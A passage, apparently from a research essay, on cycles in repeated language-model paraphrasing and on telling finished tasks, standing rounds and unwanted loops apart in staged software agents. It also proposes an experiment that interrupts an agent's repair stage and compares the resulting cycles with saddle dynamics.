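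They also edited 5 per cent of the text after every round. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.73, inserting or deleting words lowered it to 0.66, and swapping words lowered it to 0.62.

These results show that the alternation is robust, but not that the text returns to the same two versions after a disturbance. An edit might move it to another pair, much as a push moves a satellite without an engine to another orbit. One could test this by making a single edit after the cycle has formed and comparing the later texts with the original pair.

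When each new paraphrase had to differ from the last two texts, the cycle had three steps. A three-step cycle can run in two different orders, and the starting texts may determine which one occurs. Suppose the model has just three likely versions, P, Q and R. If it starts with P and Q, only R is left, and the sequence repeats as P, Q, R. If it starts with Q and P, the same rule gives Q, P, R, which is the reverse order. A disturbance that swapped the last two texts would then reverse the cycle permanently, so the order would not be a target that the system restores.

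### Finished tasks, standing rounds and unwanted loops

The instruction in these experiments was only to paraphrase, yet the text alternates between two versions, a simple pattern that appears from many starting texts and survives many disturbances. A loop can therefore have much in common with a target in Flint's sense without being what anyone wanted. For agents that work in stages, it helps to separate three cases.

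A task that can be finished has a stable end state. An agent that repairs a program might find the fault, edit the code, run the tests and stop. Its target is the working program, and the stages are a route to it. If someone else repairs the program halfway through, the agent should skip the remaining edits, perhaps after running the tests once more.

**A standing round** has no final stage. An agent that keeps a website running might inspect it, repair any fault, verify the repair and inspect it again. The agent's target could be the round itself, or it could be a working website, with the round as the means of maintaining it. An agent that aims only at a working website will skip the repair when nothing is broken.

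An agent stuck in an unwanted loop can produce the same record of stages as an agent repeating an intended routine. For example, a stuck agent might run a command, read the error message, make an ineffective change and run the command again. The procedure is sensible, but the agent gets no closer to a result. A transition table would show a strict cycle in both cases, so telling them apart requires checking what the stages achieve.

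### The text record is part of the state

When any of these agents is described as a dynamical system, its state must include everything that affects its next step. In the paraphrasing experiments, the current text was the whole state when each paraphrase depended only on that text. When the previous text also mattered, the state was a pair of texts, and the cycle length changed from two to three.

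An agent's state includes its text record, which contains its instructions, its past output and the results of its commands. It also includes the files, websites and other programs that the agent can read or change. If c is the record and w is the outside state, the rule is

(c, w) at the next step = F(c, w, chance),

where chance covers the random choice of words and unpredictable outside events.

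If the program never deletes anything from the record, the agent's full state can't repeat. After 100 inspections of the same website, the record contains 100 reports, even if the website has not changed. A cycle of stages is therefore usually a cycle in a simpler description of the agent, just as the cycle of three species leaves out the positions of the individual animals. The agent may use the reports to notice that a repair has failed repeatedly and try something else. If the program drops or summarizes older text, it may remove the evidence that would have ended a loop.

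### An experiment that interrupts a stage

A software agent might maintain a website in stages of inspection, repair and verification. The redo-or-skip test checks whether a system repeats a step after being disturbed. With a software agent, an experimenter can change the record of a step separately from its result, and can restart many copies of the agent from the same moment.

1. Define each stage before the runs begin, using observable actions such as reading the error log, changing a configuration file or loading the website. Don't rely on the agent's own description of what it is doing. People who label the actions should not know which condition a run belongs to.
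2. Let the agent run undisturbed and count the transitions. Check whether the last two stages predict the next one better than the current stage does.
3. Stop the agent after a repair and save its record together with all the files it can affect. Services that can't be copied need simulated replacements.
4. Start 100 copies in each of four conditions, with the repair either kept or undone and its entry in the record either kept or removed.
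5. Record at least one full round after the restart.

As a control, experimenters should remove an irrelevant passage of the same length from some copies, since any gap in the record might confuse the model. The agent should also have to check the file itself to find out whether the repair is still there.

| What determines the next stage | Repair recorded and kept | Recorded but undone | Kept but not recorded | Undone and not recorded |
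|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text record | Verify | Verify | Repair | Repair |
| A check of the file | Verify | Repair | Verify | Repair |
| A fixed schedule in the program | Verify | Verify | Verify | Verify |

The two middle conditions are the most informative because in them the record doesn't match the file. With 100 copies per condition, the difference between two repair rates has a standard error of at most about 7 percentage points, so a 20-point difference would be unlikely to arise by chance.

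What the agent does after verification also matters. If the repair is recorded as complete but the fault remains, an agent that follows its record will move on to verification and find the fault, and should then return to the repair. An agent on a fixed schedule will also verify, but will then go back to inspection whatever the result.

Further changes can distinguish the three kinds of run. If the experimenter supplies the finished result early and the agent stops, its target is probably the result. In a standing round, the experimenter can keep the website working for a long time and count how often the agent makes an unnecessary repair. To test for an unwanted loop, the experimenter can make the repeated command ineffective and see whether the agent ever abandons it. The best evidence that the order of the stages controls an agent's behaviour is that it still follows the full round when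 a stage has become pointless, although such an agent may also be the least useful.

### Where the saddles are

| System | Link to saddle dynamics |
|---|---|
| Simulated snake robot | The controller's equations contain the saddles |
| Simulated handwriting | The agent's model contains the saddles, but their presence in a brain is a hypothesis |
| The car that parks and returns | Friston and Ao compare it to winnerless competition, and changing satisfaction drives the switching |
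| Inoue and colleagues' network | No chain of saddles in the design, but positive Lyapunov exponents during irregular switching |
| Repeated paraphrasing | Measured two-step and three-step cycles, with no evidence of saddles |
| Language-model agents that work in stages | Analogy only |

The cycles in the paraphrasing experiments resemble a limit cycle that moves in discrete steps, because the wording changed noticeably in every round. Near a saddle, a text would stay almost the same for many rounds before changing.

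For agents, evidence of a saddle would be a measurable quantity inside the model that starts small, grows exponentially during a stage and triggers the transition when it reaches a certain level. Raising that quantity slightly at the start should then shorten the stage by a predictable amount, while raising it slightly near the end should make almost no difference. A fixed order of stages with variable lengths would not be enough, because a stage may last a long time if the tests run slowly or the agent needs several attempts.
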